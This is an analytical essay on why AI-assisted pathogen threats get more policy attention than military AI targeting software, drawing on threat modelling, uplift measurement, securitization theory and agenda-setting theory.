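# Why some AI threat models dominate policy attention while others are neglected

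## Threat models, policy attention and what neglect means

Governments and AI companies give more attention to some of the ways artificial intelligence can contribute to harm than to others. Some dangers have their own tests, thresholds and reporting rules, while others get only a paragraph in a declaration, or nothing. Researchers, campaigners and officials disagree about whether this division of effort makes sense, and two threats illustrate the disagreement.

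In one threat model, a person with little scientific training asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous pathogen, and its answers help them complete steps they would otherwise have failed. In another, an army feeds phone records, photographs and message data into software that identifies likely fighters, and officers order strikes on the people it flags.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a fixation on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction has hidden the military uses of AI that already endanger civilians. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defends the emphasis on the grounds that AI could add to what existing tools allow and lead, by a credible route, to severe, sudden and irreversible harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

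### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom. Threat modeling comes from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts either start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it.

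In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind uses threat modelling to find the level of capability at which a model would greatly increase someone's power to do severe harm. Its researchers can then design tests that show when a model is approaching that level, and choose safeguards to match. Under a procedure like this, researchers have no threshold to test against for a danger that nobody has modelled.

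A usable threat model has at least five parts: an actor, a capability, a pathway, a victim and a scale. Developers mostly test for capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that analyses of capability alone often miss the actor's behavior, the target and the precise path to harm. Here are the parts for the two threats.

| Part | The pathogen threat | The targeting threat |
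|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or small group with little training and a wish to do harm | A state's armed forces, with the companies that supply them |
| Capability | A general-purpose model that gives expert-level laboratory guidance | Software, specialised or general-purpose, that sifts personal data and proposes targets |
| Pathway | The person gets advice and materials, makes the pathogen and releases it | The army collects data, the software flags people or buildings, officers approve, forces strike |
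| Victim | Anyone the disease reaches | People whom the software flags wrongly, and civilians near a target |
| Scale | Possibly very many deaths from one release | Deaths strike by strike, rising with the number and speed of attacks |

In both columns, whether harm occurs depends on what a person does with the software's output. The worry is that AI will give the novice the missing skill needed to cause harm, and that it will weaken the judgement the officer uses to prevent it.

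The word "threat" also fits the left-hand column better. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that "threat modelling" implies a hostile actor, which some AI risks lack. The Frontier Model Forum writes of "adversaries". But an army with targeting software is usually not an adversary of the company that sold it the software, or of the government that would write the rules, which may be the army's own government. The army also need not intend anything unlawful. A civilian can die because the software misread a pattern and an officer trusted it. A definition that includes "who or what" and does not require malice covers both cases.

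### Weapons, models and uplift

CBRN threats are threats of mass harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials, and the pathogen threat is one of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis for governments, defines a biological weapon in its glossary as any pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation.

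A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can leave the category without changing, as newer models surpass it. Much military software was never in the category. Khlaaf and colleagues note that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used to propose targets in Gaza, are not general-purpose models. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, a news report on their paper, mistakenly describes Lavender as one. The distinction matters because a rule for frontier models would not cover a specialised system. Specialised systems and general-purpose models can also be used together. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces in the 2026 campaign against Iran identified priority targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had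 Anthropic's Claude language model integrated into it.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

People in the group without AI can still use search engines and reference works. Suppose 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with those tools, and 20 in 100 do so when they also have a chatbot. U, the ratio of the two success rates, is then 2. It is also 2 if success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so the ratio means little without the rates themselves. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before, but in a small trial it may only mean that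 success without AI is rare.

Other organisations use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI safety institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Even the narrow sense needs a threat model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that uplift is hard to measure until someone specifies the actor, their motives and their resources. A result for first-year students may be a poor guide to the uplift for a trained microbiologist or a well-funded group.

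### Targeting software and autonomous weapons

Military surveillance and targeting is the use of AI to gather intelligence, watch people and select targets. Military writers call the field ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Much of the software consists of decision support systems, which may describe a situation (for example, by filtering and flagging data), predict what an enemy will do, or recommend an action.

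An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle. This definition does not require the weapon to contain any AI, and it includes landmines.

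*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) places the two technologies in a four-phase targeting cycle. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and someone assesses the result. Autonomous weapons act only during the mission, while decision support systems can be used at several points, including when staff draw up target lists long before anyone fires. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas a decision support system's mistake kills only if people act on it.

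That difference determines which debates cover the targeting threat. The ICRC's paper excludes decision support. The provisional definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) likewise covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A treaty using that definition might not apply to the officer with the list of names. The distinction is less firm in practice, because a person who relies too heavily on the software can end up passively approving whatever it recommends, as Blanchard and Bruun caution.

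### Concern, attention, action and priority

People who argue about which AI dangers get too much attention often confuse four things. Public concern is how worried people are, which surveys can measure. Policy attention is the space a threat gets in laws, official documents, hearings, budgets and tests, whether or not binding rules follow. Binding action is narrower, and requires a rule that someone must obey and an authority that can respond to a breach. Justified priority is a judgement about how much attention a threat should get.

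Autonomous weapons show that a threat can receive a lot of policy attention without leading to binding action. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces the work of the UN expert group back to 2013. By August 2026 more than 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, but the campaign was still pressing governments to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch similarly complains that summits and declarations on military AI more broadly do not get beyond abstract talk about "responsibility".

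The pathogen threat shows a different gap, in which a company can spend heavily on a danger that no law requires it to consider. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary.

Justified priority is the only one of these that counting documents cannot establish. Officials may have written a thousand documents about a threat because it is grave, because it is easy to explain, or because a well-organised group kept raising it.

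### Three standards of neglect

A threat is neglected if it gets less attention than some standard calls for. Low attention alone is not enough, since a trivial danger should get little. People in this dispute use at least three different standards and rarely say which one they mean.

One standard is expected harm. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A hypothetical threat with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected harm as one that is certain to kill 1,000 people every year, which is 1,000 deaths a year. By this standard, a government that gave nine-tenths of its attention to the first threat would be neglecting the second.

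Reasonable people could reject that verdict. Someone who shares the Frontier Model Forum's view that sudden, irreversible harms call for prevention in advance might give a million deaths at once more weight than the multiplication does. Someone else might object to comparing the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is a guess, with recorded yearly deaths.

Only the harm that AI adds should count against AI. For the pathogen threat, uplift is a large part of that calculation. For the targeting threat, the comparison is with the same army fighting the same war without the software, and AI could either increase or reduce the harm. The Belfer Center expects that better target recognition could reduce misidentification and harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that AI allows attacks at a speed and scale that can make proper precautions difficult or impossible.

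Another standard is how much harm extra effort would prevent. A large danger may already have so many people working on it that one more changes little, or it may be one that no effort can reduce. Formulas for setting priorities try to account for this. By this standard, part of a threat can be neglected even when the threat as a whole gets plenty of attention. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, judges that safeguards on frontier models alone are unlikely to deal with open-source biological tools already in circulation. If so, another round of chatbot tests might prevent less harm than early work on those tools. On the targeting threat, Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common good practices for testing military AI, which could prevent a lot of harm for little effort if armed forces adopted them, but almost none if they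 did not.

The remaining standard is whether older law already covers a threat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, whether or not a chatbot helped. The GGE on LAWS text likewise applies the laws of war (international humanitarian law) to all weapons, past, present and future. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then claim it had no time to check.

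Privacy law could in principle intervene earlier, by restricting the use of data. Whittaker told Defense One that broader US privacy law could reduce adversaries' access to the personal data companies use to train models. The campaign group Article 36 wants rules that recognise people's right to refuse the use of their data in military targeting. But privacy laws commonly make exceptions for national security, and they usually offer little protection to people being watched by a foreign army.

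People disagree about how much reassurance older law offers. The ICRC holds that existing law already constrains autonomous weapons strictly, and in the same paper it calls for new binding rules, partly so that developers and users know where the limits lie. A general duty to take precautions does not specify how long an officer should spend checking a name.

A single threat can be neglected by one standard and not by another. Suppose that targeting software adds many civilian deaths and that officials give it a small share of their time. It is neglected by expected harm, but much less so by coverage, because every strike already falls under the laws of war. Or suppose that the pathogen threat gets more attention than any other AI danger. If its worst case is bad enough, it could still get too little attention for its expected harm, even though an old treaty bans the weapon and the next chatbot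 test would prevent almost nothing.

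## Securitization theory and analyses of how AI is described as a danger

Securitization theory tries to explain why governments may treat a minor danger as an emergency but not a grave one. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory suggests one reason officials might find it easier to raise the alarm about chatbots and pathogens than about the software their own armies use to choose targets.

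### The five parts of securitization

Wæver started from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to do things. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married rather than reporting on a marriage. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, explains that Wæver applied this idea to leaders' statements that something is a security threat. Such a statement sounds like a description, but the leader is also claiming a right to do whatever it takes to stop the threat.

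In the 1998 book, the process has five parts. A *securitizing actor*, such as a political leader, government department, lobbyist or pressure group, presents something as an *existential threat*. The *referent object* is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake, such as a state or its citizens. The actor asks an *audience* to accept *exceptional measures*, steps that ordinary politics would not allow. Until the audience agrees, the attempt is only a "securitizing move", which can fail.

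Baele and Thomson use Covid-19 as an example. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war. The virus was the existential threat, the nation and its people were the referent objects, the public was the audience, and lockdown was the exceptional measure. Swedish leaders faced the same virus but resisted this kind of language and appealed to individual responsibility, so the biology of the virus can't account for the difference.

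The Copenhagen School mostly disapproved of securitization because it helps leaders escape scrutiny and shuts down debate. They preferred *desecuritization*, which means returning an issue to ordinary political bargaining. So a threat that nobody has securitized isn't necessarily neglected. Aviation regulators, for example, use routine rules to prevent crashes from causes such as metal fatigue, and declaring a security emergency would not make passengers safer.

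The 1998 book was vague about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, review several attempts to fix this. One distinguishes moral support from formal support. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got the agreement he needed from Parliament. On this view, the audience that matters most is the one with the power to authorise the measures.

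Thierry Balzacq and others argue that security policy can grow through routine practices, without any dramatic speech. His study of the EU's shared databases found that linking them helped turn some of the officials who used them into security professionals. Military surveillance could spread in a similar way, through contracts and software updates, and a researcher who read only speeches would miss it.

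### Risks, and threats to humanity

In 2012 the political scientist Olaf Corry proposed that talk of risk follows a different logic from talk of threats. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) restates the distinction between a threat, which implies a direct chain of harm, and a risk, which is a condition that makes future harm possible. Governments defend themselves against threats, often with exceptional measures. They manage risks, possibly indefinitely, with precautions and safety margins.

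An official who warns that a particular terrorist group is using a chatbot to grow a pathogen is describing a threat, while one who wants developers to test every new model because any of them might help someone do so is describing a risk. AI companies' uplift tests treat the danger as a risk, even though the catastrophe the companies have in mind is as frightening as any threat.

In 2009, Buzan and Wæver extended the theory with the idea of macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a single state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. They doubted that humanity would last well in this role. According to the summary of their argument in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), states and civilisations last better as referent objects, possibly because each faces a clear rival that strengthens its sense of identity. Humanity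 has no such rival, unless people come to see AI as one.

### Why a state rarely accuses itself

The table below applies the five parts to the pathogen threat and the targeting threat. It splits the targeting threat in two because the answers depend heavily on whose software it is.

| Part | The pathogen threat | A state's own targeting software | A rival's targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Ministers, security agencies, scientists, AI companies | Campaigners and humanitarian organisations; the government would have to accuse itself | Ministers, generals, intelligence agencies |
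| Existential threat | An outsider with a pathogen | The state's own way of fighting | A hostile army that finds and strikes targets faster |
| Referent object | The nation, or humanity | Civilians, often in another country | The nation |
| Audience | Legislators and voters, who could be victims themselves | Legislators and voters, who usually have little to fear from it | Legislators and voters, who could be victims themselves |
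| Exceptional measures | Compulsory limits on models, screening of DNA orders | Limits on the state's own forces | Export controls, and faster development of the state's own military AI |

Officials who warn about pathogens can present the state as protecting the public from outsiders. To warn about the state's own targeting software, they would have to tell the public that something they approved, paid for and perhaps depend on is a danger. Wæver wrote that something is "a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". If he was right, a practice that the elites themselves run is unlikely to become one.

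The people most at risk may also be unable to speak up. Balzacq and colleagues cite Lene Hansen, who used the example of honour killings to show that silence can keep women insecure more effectively than words. A man whom software has flagged as a fighter is in a similar position, because he probably doesn't know he has been flagged and has no vote in the country whose legislature could change the rules.

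This is an inference from the theory and needs to be checked against cases that might contradict it. A rival's military AI is one such case, because states readily securitize it. According to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, American intelligence agencies warned in their 2026 threat assessment that adversaries were weaponising AI to increase their military power. Governments therefore do pay attention to military AI when a rival has it. Their usual response is to build a better system, so attention to military AI can rise without more scrutiny of the risk that a state's own software poses to civilians.

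The history of biological weapons is a harder test, because the United States gave up its own offensive programme, which a state that never questioned its own conduct would not have done. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say it did so to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries. The government could restrain itself because it presented its own programme as a source of danger from other people. Campaigners could make the same argument about targeting software by warning that it will leak or that enemies will copy it. They would probably meet more resistance, since armies expect a lot from AI.

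Pressure groups can also be securitizing actors, and the campaign against autonomous weapons shows how much support they can win. The states that have declared themselves ready to negotiate give the campaign a good deal of moral support, but formal support has to come from governments, including those that want the weapons. Tony Blair, by contrast, had formal support for invading Iraq but not enough moral support, and the invasion still went ahead.

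Simpler explanations remain possible. Officials may say little about their own targeting software because it is secret, because they believe the laws of war already cover it, or because they think it saves civilian lives. Analyzing their speeches would not show which reason applies, because they would say equally little in each case.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched systematically for securitization in American writing about AI. They work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study. They chose 25 "speech acts" by US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and news media, and tagged passages with 30 codes.

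The published counts cover nine codes. "Security" was used most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135), while "threat" was used 383 times and "adversary" 255. The table shows how often "security" and the other codes overlapped with five words for danger, along with the count for each code.

| Code | Uses | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" | With "catastrophic" | With "harm" |
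|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 25 | 29 | 10 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 13 | 41 | 9 |
| Militarization | 575 | 27 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Protection | 388 | 27 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Impact | 293 | 45 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

Government texts fell into two main patterns. In the threat-based pattern, officials name an adversary and call for urgent action. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, follows this pattern. It mentions China 696 times, and "militarization" made up 10.67% of its codings, compared with 3.34% for "regulation". In the risk-based pattern, officials look for underlying causes of harm and propose continuing oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI follows this pattern, with "regulation" making up 20.32% of its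 codings and "militarization" 1.60%. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither pattern and treated AI as ordinary politics.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the institutions, because a security commission writes about enemies while the White House writes about policy. They also consider party as an explanation. Most of the threat-based texts came from the first Trump administration and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive, and an order Trump signed in 2020 does not fit the pattern.

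The overlaps are relevant to self-accusation, although the study was not about that. "Militarization" overlapped with "harm" in 2 of its 575 uses (about 0.3%), and "regulation" did so in 9 of 457 (about 2%). "Adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. This is roughly what one would expect if Americans wrote about military AI as something rivals have or the country needs, and seldom as something that hurts people. However, the numbers are so small that coding a few passages differently would change the ratio.

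There are other reasons for caution. The researchers searched government websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so "security" was bound to score highly. Raw counts also give long documents more weight than short ones. A comparison between one report from 2019 and one order from 2023 can't separate the effect of the institution from the effects of the party in power and the release of ChatGPT between those dates.

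Corpora of this size are common in the field. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, another analysis based on securitization theory, used 44 documents that its authors considered influential. Baele and Thomson complain that securitization researchers almost never explain how they chose their speeches, and by that standard Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do well. Their 25 texts are good evidence that both patterns exist, sometimes within one government, but poor evidence of how common either is. None of the nine published counts covers biological weapons, surveillance or targeting, so the study can't show which of the two threats gets more attention.

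### The nation or humanity

Most of the technical and scientific texts in the study had a different referent object: humanity. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, likewise warned of catastrophe for humanity, but proposed addressing it through research and international governance.

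Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, thought the choice between nation and humanity had large consequences. In his dissertation, whose abstract is reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked why states keep failing to act against dangers to everyone. He examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the making of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014.

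Sears argued that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can act for humanity. If their leaders try to protect humanity, they may agree on joint measures. If each tries to protect its own nation, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger, and the attempt at joint action fails. According to Sears, whether leaders put humanity or their own nation first is influenced by the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups pushing each view, and what leaders believe about the threat.

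Critics have used this theory against *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before China does. The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. On Sears's reasoning, such writing could help cause the race it describes. Once leaders believe their country's survival depends on winning, a joint pause becomes very hard to negotiate, and even the leading country will find it hard to slow down.

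Aschenbrenner could reply with his own argument that a lead of one or two years would leave time to spend an extra six months on making the technology safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. The disagreement is partly about whether a government with the longer lead would use it for safety. Sears's cases give reasons to doubt that it would, but they don't settle the question.

Sears's theory also has problems. He counts macrosecuritization as a failure when states don't respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. His claim that national framing causes the failure needs evidence, and he has only three main cases, one of them unfinished. Rivalry could also produce both the nationalist language and the lack of agreement, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization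 of Global Threats*, instead connect the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change to the way people think about humanity's time as finite.

Not everyone who works in national security is committed to the AI race. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the survey. Others in the field are moving towards a more national framing. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, describes new AI model releases as "national security events".

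Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's account but argue that the referent object matters less than how people frame the threat and what measures follow. A government that made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft would also keep those models from terrorists. Their clearest example is biological weapons. A state that required safeguards on models, or stricter screening of DNA orders, purely to protect its own citizens would also make other countries safer. They add that states gave up their biological weapons for national reasons before negotiating the 1972 convention. That history is less encouraging given that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the convention.

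Still, the example helps to explain why the pathogen threat is taken seriously almost everywhere. Someone who cares about the nation and someone who cares about humanity can support the same rule, and every government has an interest in preventing private actors from carrying out mass killings. No similar coalition supports restricting targeting software. People who put the nation first see it as an asset, and people worried about human extinction think it kills too few at a time to count as that kind of threat, unless they see it as a step towards something worse.

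Hobson and Corry warn that "existential security", Sears's proposal for a security policy aimed at the survival of humankind, has dangers too. Somebody has to decide who speaks for humanity and what protecting it requires, and Hobson and Corry expect the powerful to decide. The result could be a "global security elite" that pursues its own interests in everyone's name. Because risks, unlike enemies, are everywhere and never go away, measures against them could spread without limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to pervasive global surveillance to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology.

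Securitization theory treats surveillance as an exceptional measure that an audience accepts because it is afraid. A successful campaign about AI-made pathogens could therefore worsen another AI threat by helping to justify more AI-assisted surveillance of the public. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes the related accusation that talk of an arms race and of existential risk is helping to justify the faster rollout of military AI. Hobson and Corry argue from concepts and from the long record of violence committed in the name of civilisation, but they don't present a case in which a policy to protect humanity from AI has had these effects.

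### China and the European Union

The work discussed so far comes mostly from the United States and Britain, and critics have long complained that securitization theory assumes a Western democracy. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applies the theory to Chinese official writing and argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the regime's concern for its own security make this easier. The audience here is people the government wants to put to work, and the measures include building more AI.

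Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes a more defensive reaction. ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders worry about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the regime and its ideology, and they responded by regulating generative AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see a cycle in which policy moves between control and growth, depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy are.

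In Zeng's account, the regime is among the things that need protection, so the state's own surveillance would count as part of the defence. This example from a very different political system fits the idea that states rarely accuse themselves. The support is weak, however, because nobody would expect the Chinese government to denounce its own surveillance in official documents.

European Union officials have mostly avoided the language of threats. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025) analyses EU policy on AI as "riskification", Corry's term for the risk logic. The referent objects are fundamental rights, the democratic system and safety. The European Commission stated in its 2020 white paper on AI that the document did not address military uses, although an organisation that starts from people's rights might be expected to worry about armies that misidentify civilians.

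Lingevičius's *Tracing Military AI in the EU* reports that the European Parliament has pressed for a more active approach to military AI, while the Commission has kept it outside the scope of its AI policy. The EU's limited powers over defence, which member states guard closely, may be enough to explain the Commission's silence, whatever officials think about the software. A reluctance to accuse European armies could also explain it.

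*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict. In the EU texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health", which scored 0.517 out of a maximum of 1. In the US texts it was "robustness" (0.383), and in the Chinese texts, where one word means both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that, under the name of safety, the EU is regulating a product that needs a certificate, the United States a system that has to work reliably, and China an influence on social order.

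The European result draws on a lot of text, but the American one is weakly supported. Guo and Zhang slide a window of 15 words along each text and count the windows in which two words appear together. A word that occurs once should fall into 15 successive windows, and 15 is the count they give for "robustness" in the American texts. The finding that Americans understand AI safety as robustness therefore seems to rest on a single use of the word.

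Their criticism of securitization theory is stronger than this evidence. They say the theory explains how people present something as a threat but often leaves out what happens afterwards, when existing institutions respond with procedures they already know how to run. That would help explain the form of the response to the pathogen threat. Testing a product before release is a familiar job for companies and regulators, but no equally familiar office inspects an army's target lists on behalf of the people on them.

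### Framing and real danger

Securitization theorists deliberately set aside the question of whether a threat is real. Balzacq and colleagues mention that George W. Bush convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, although those weapons did not exist. Macron declared war on a real virus, which killed millions of people. The theory counts both as successful securitizations.

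Securitization theory can't settle whether policy attention matches danger. Officials may have securitized AI-made pathogens without exaggerating the threat, and their silence about targeting software doesn't prove that the software does great harm. Rita Floyd, who criticizes the original theory's blanket disapproval of securitization, has proposed criteria for when it is morally right. Applying criteria like hers to AI would require evidence about the danger itself, which speech analysis can't supply.

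In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the reasons people give for believing that AI could escape human control and pose an existential risk. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on this risk and found many bold claims with little support, often based on comparisons between machines and people. They argue that this speculation gets in the way of regulating present harms, and cite AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups as one problem that critics want to put first. Their criticism applies to the papers on loss of control that they collected in September 2024. A biologist can worry about what novices might do with chatbots without accepting the claims in those papers.

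A review of arguments about existential risk does not show that regulators would otherwise have spent their time on policing. Securitization theory, at least in its original form, is little help with this question either, because it covers one issue at a time. It can describe how officials came to treat pathogens as an emergency, but not whether they would otherwise have spent that time on something else.

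## Agenda-setting theory and tests of whether one AI fear crowds out another

Officials face far more problems than they can take up. Agenda-setting is the process that decides which ones they deal with, and political scientists have explained it by timing, scarce attention and power. These explanations lead to different expectations about the pathogen and targeting threats, and about whether less talk about one would help people worried about the other.

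### Timing, scarcity and power

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes of government. A policy window opens when the streams meet, and "policy entrepreneurs" with a proposal ready try to get it through before the window closes. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) applies the model to age ratings for song lyrics, where research on children's exposure supplies the problem, software that detects explicit lyrics supplies the proposal, and momentum behind online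 safety laws supplies the politics.

If Kingdon is right, the pathogen threat should get policy attention whenever something frightening happens, because a minister can announce tests of AI models within weeks. The targeting threat has well-publicised problems and some proposals, including the UN expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons. It mostly lacks political support, since many of the governments that would have to agree want targeting software. People seeking action on this threat should expect a long wait and then a brief chance, perhaps after a scandal or an election.

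Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a legislature can attend to only a few issues at once, so small groups of specialists run most policy out of public view, and little changes for years. Then an outside event or a new way of describing the issue ends the specialists' control, and attention rises sharply. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

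American energy policy is an example of political attention jumping after a long stable period. *Estimation of Several Political Action Effects of Energy Prices* (2015) reports that congressional hearings on oil and gas stayed at a steady low level from 1945 to the late 1960s. With the energy crisis of the 1970s, the Senate's average rose from 4.0 to 15.1 hearings a year. Attention to duller subjects can jump too. *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament* (2016) found that members' attention to fisheries was fairly steady for a decade and then rose in 2010, after the European Commission had consulted the public on reform.

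Officers, military lawyers and contractors could manage a subject like targeting software quietly for a long time before attention to it jumps. Because attention is scarce, a jump in attention to one issue also leaves less for others. But the theory does not require those others to be related issues. A committee that adds a hearing on AI and pathogens might drop one on AI and policing, or one on fisheries.

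In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that political scientists who studied only decisions overlooked a second way people use power, which is to keep awkward issues from coming up for decision. If they are right, governments that are reluctant to accuse themselves will keep their own targeting software off the agendas they control.

Evidence of suppression is hard to find because an issue that someone suppressed and an issue that nobody thought of are both missing from the minutes. A researcher has to find somebody who tried to raise the issue and failed, or somebody who explained beforehand why it would not come up. For example, ten weeks before Britain's AI summit, the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) that if China attended, "the military aspect will be off the agenda", citing tensions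 between China and the United States. He also saw little hope of a global consensus on military AI, given the standstill over autonomous weapons at the UN, where Britain had at times blocked progress.

### How the window opened in 2023

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates British worries about catastrophic AI back to around 2012, when the progress of companies like London-based DeepMind began to cause concern. Regulators at the time were talking about bias and discrimination instead. By 2022 the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy that left AI largely to existing regulators.

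The problem stream changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No disaster had happened, but a popular product made catastrophe seem plausible to politicians. Perrigo reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (*Time*, 2023) that the chatbot's popularity "breathed life into a formerly-niche school of thought" about existential risk. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training large systems, and in May scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

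Several proposals were available by the summer. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety purposes. The next day, Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, called for a national laboratory to work with companies and other countries on safe development. Britain also had a Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government could turn into a permanent institute, and Sunak proposed a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These measures suited a danger that researchers can look for by testing a model, but would not have helped anyone inspect an army's target list.

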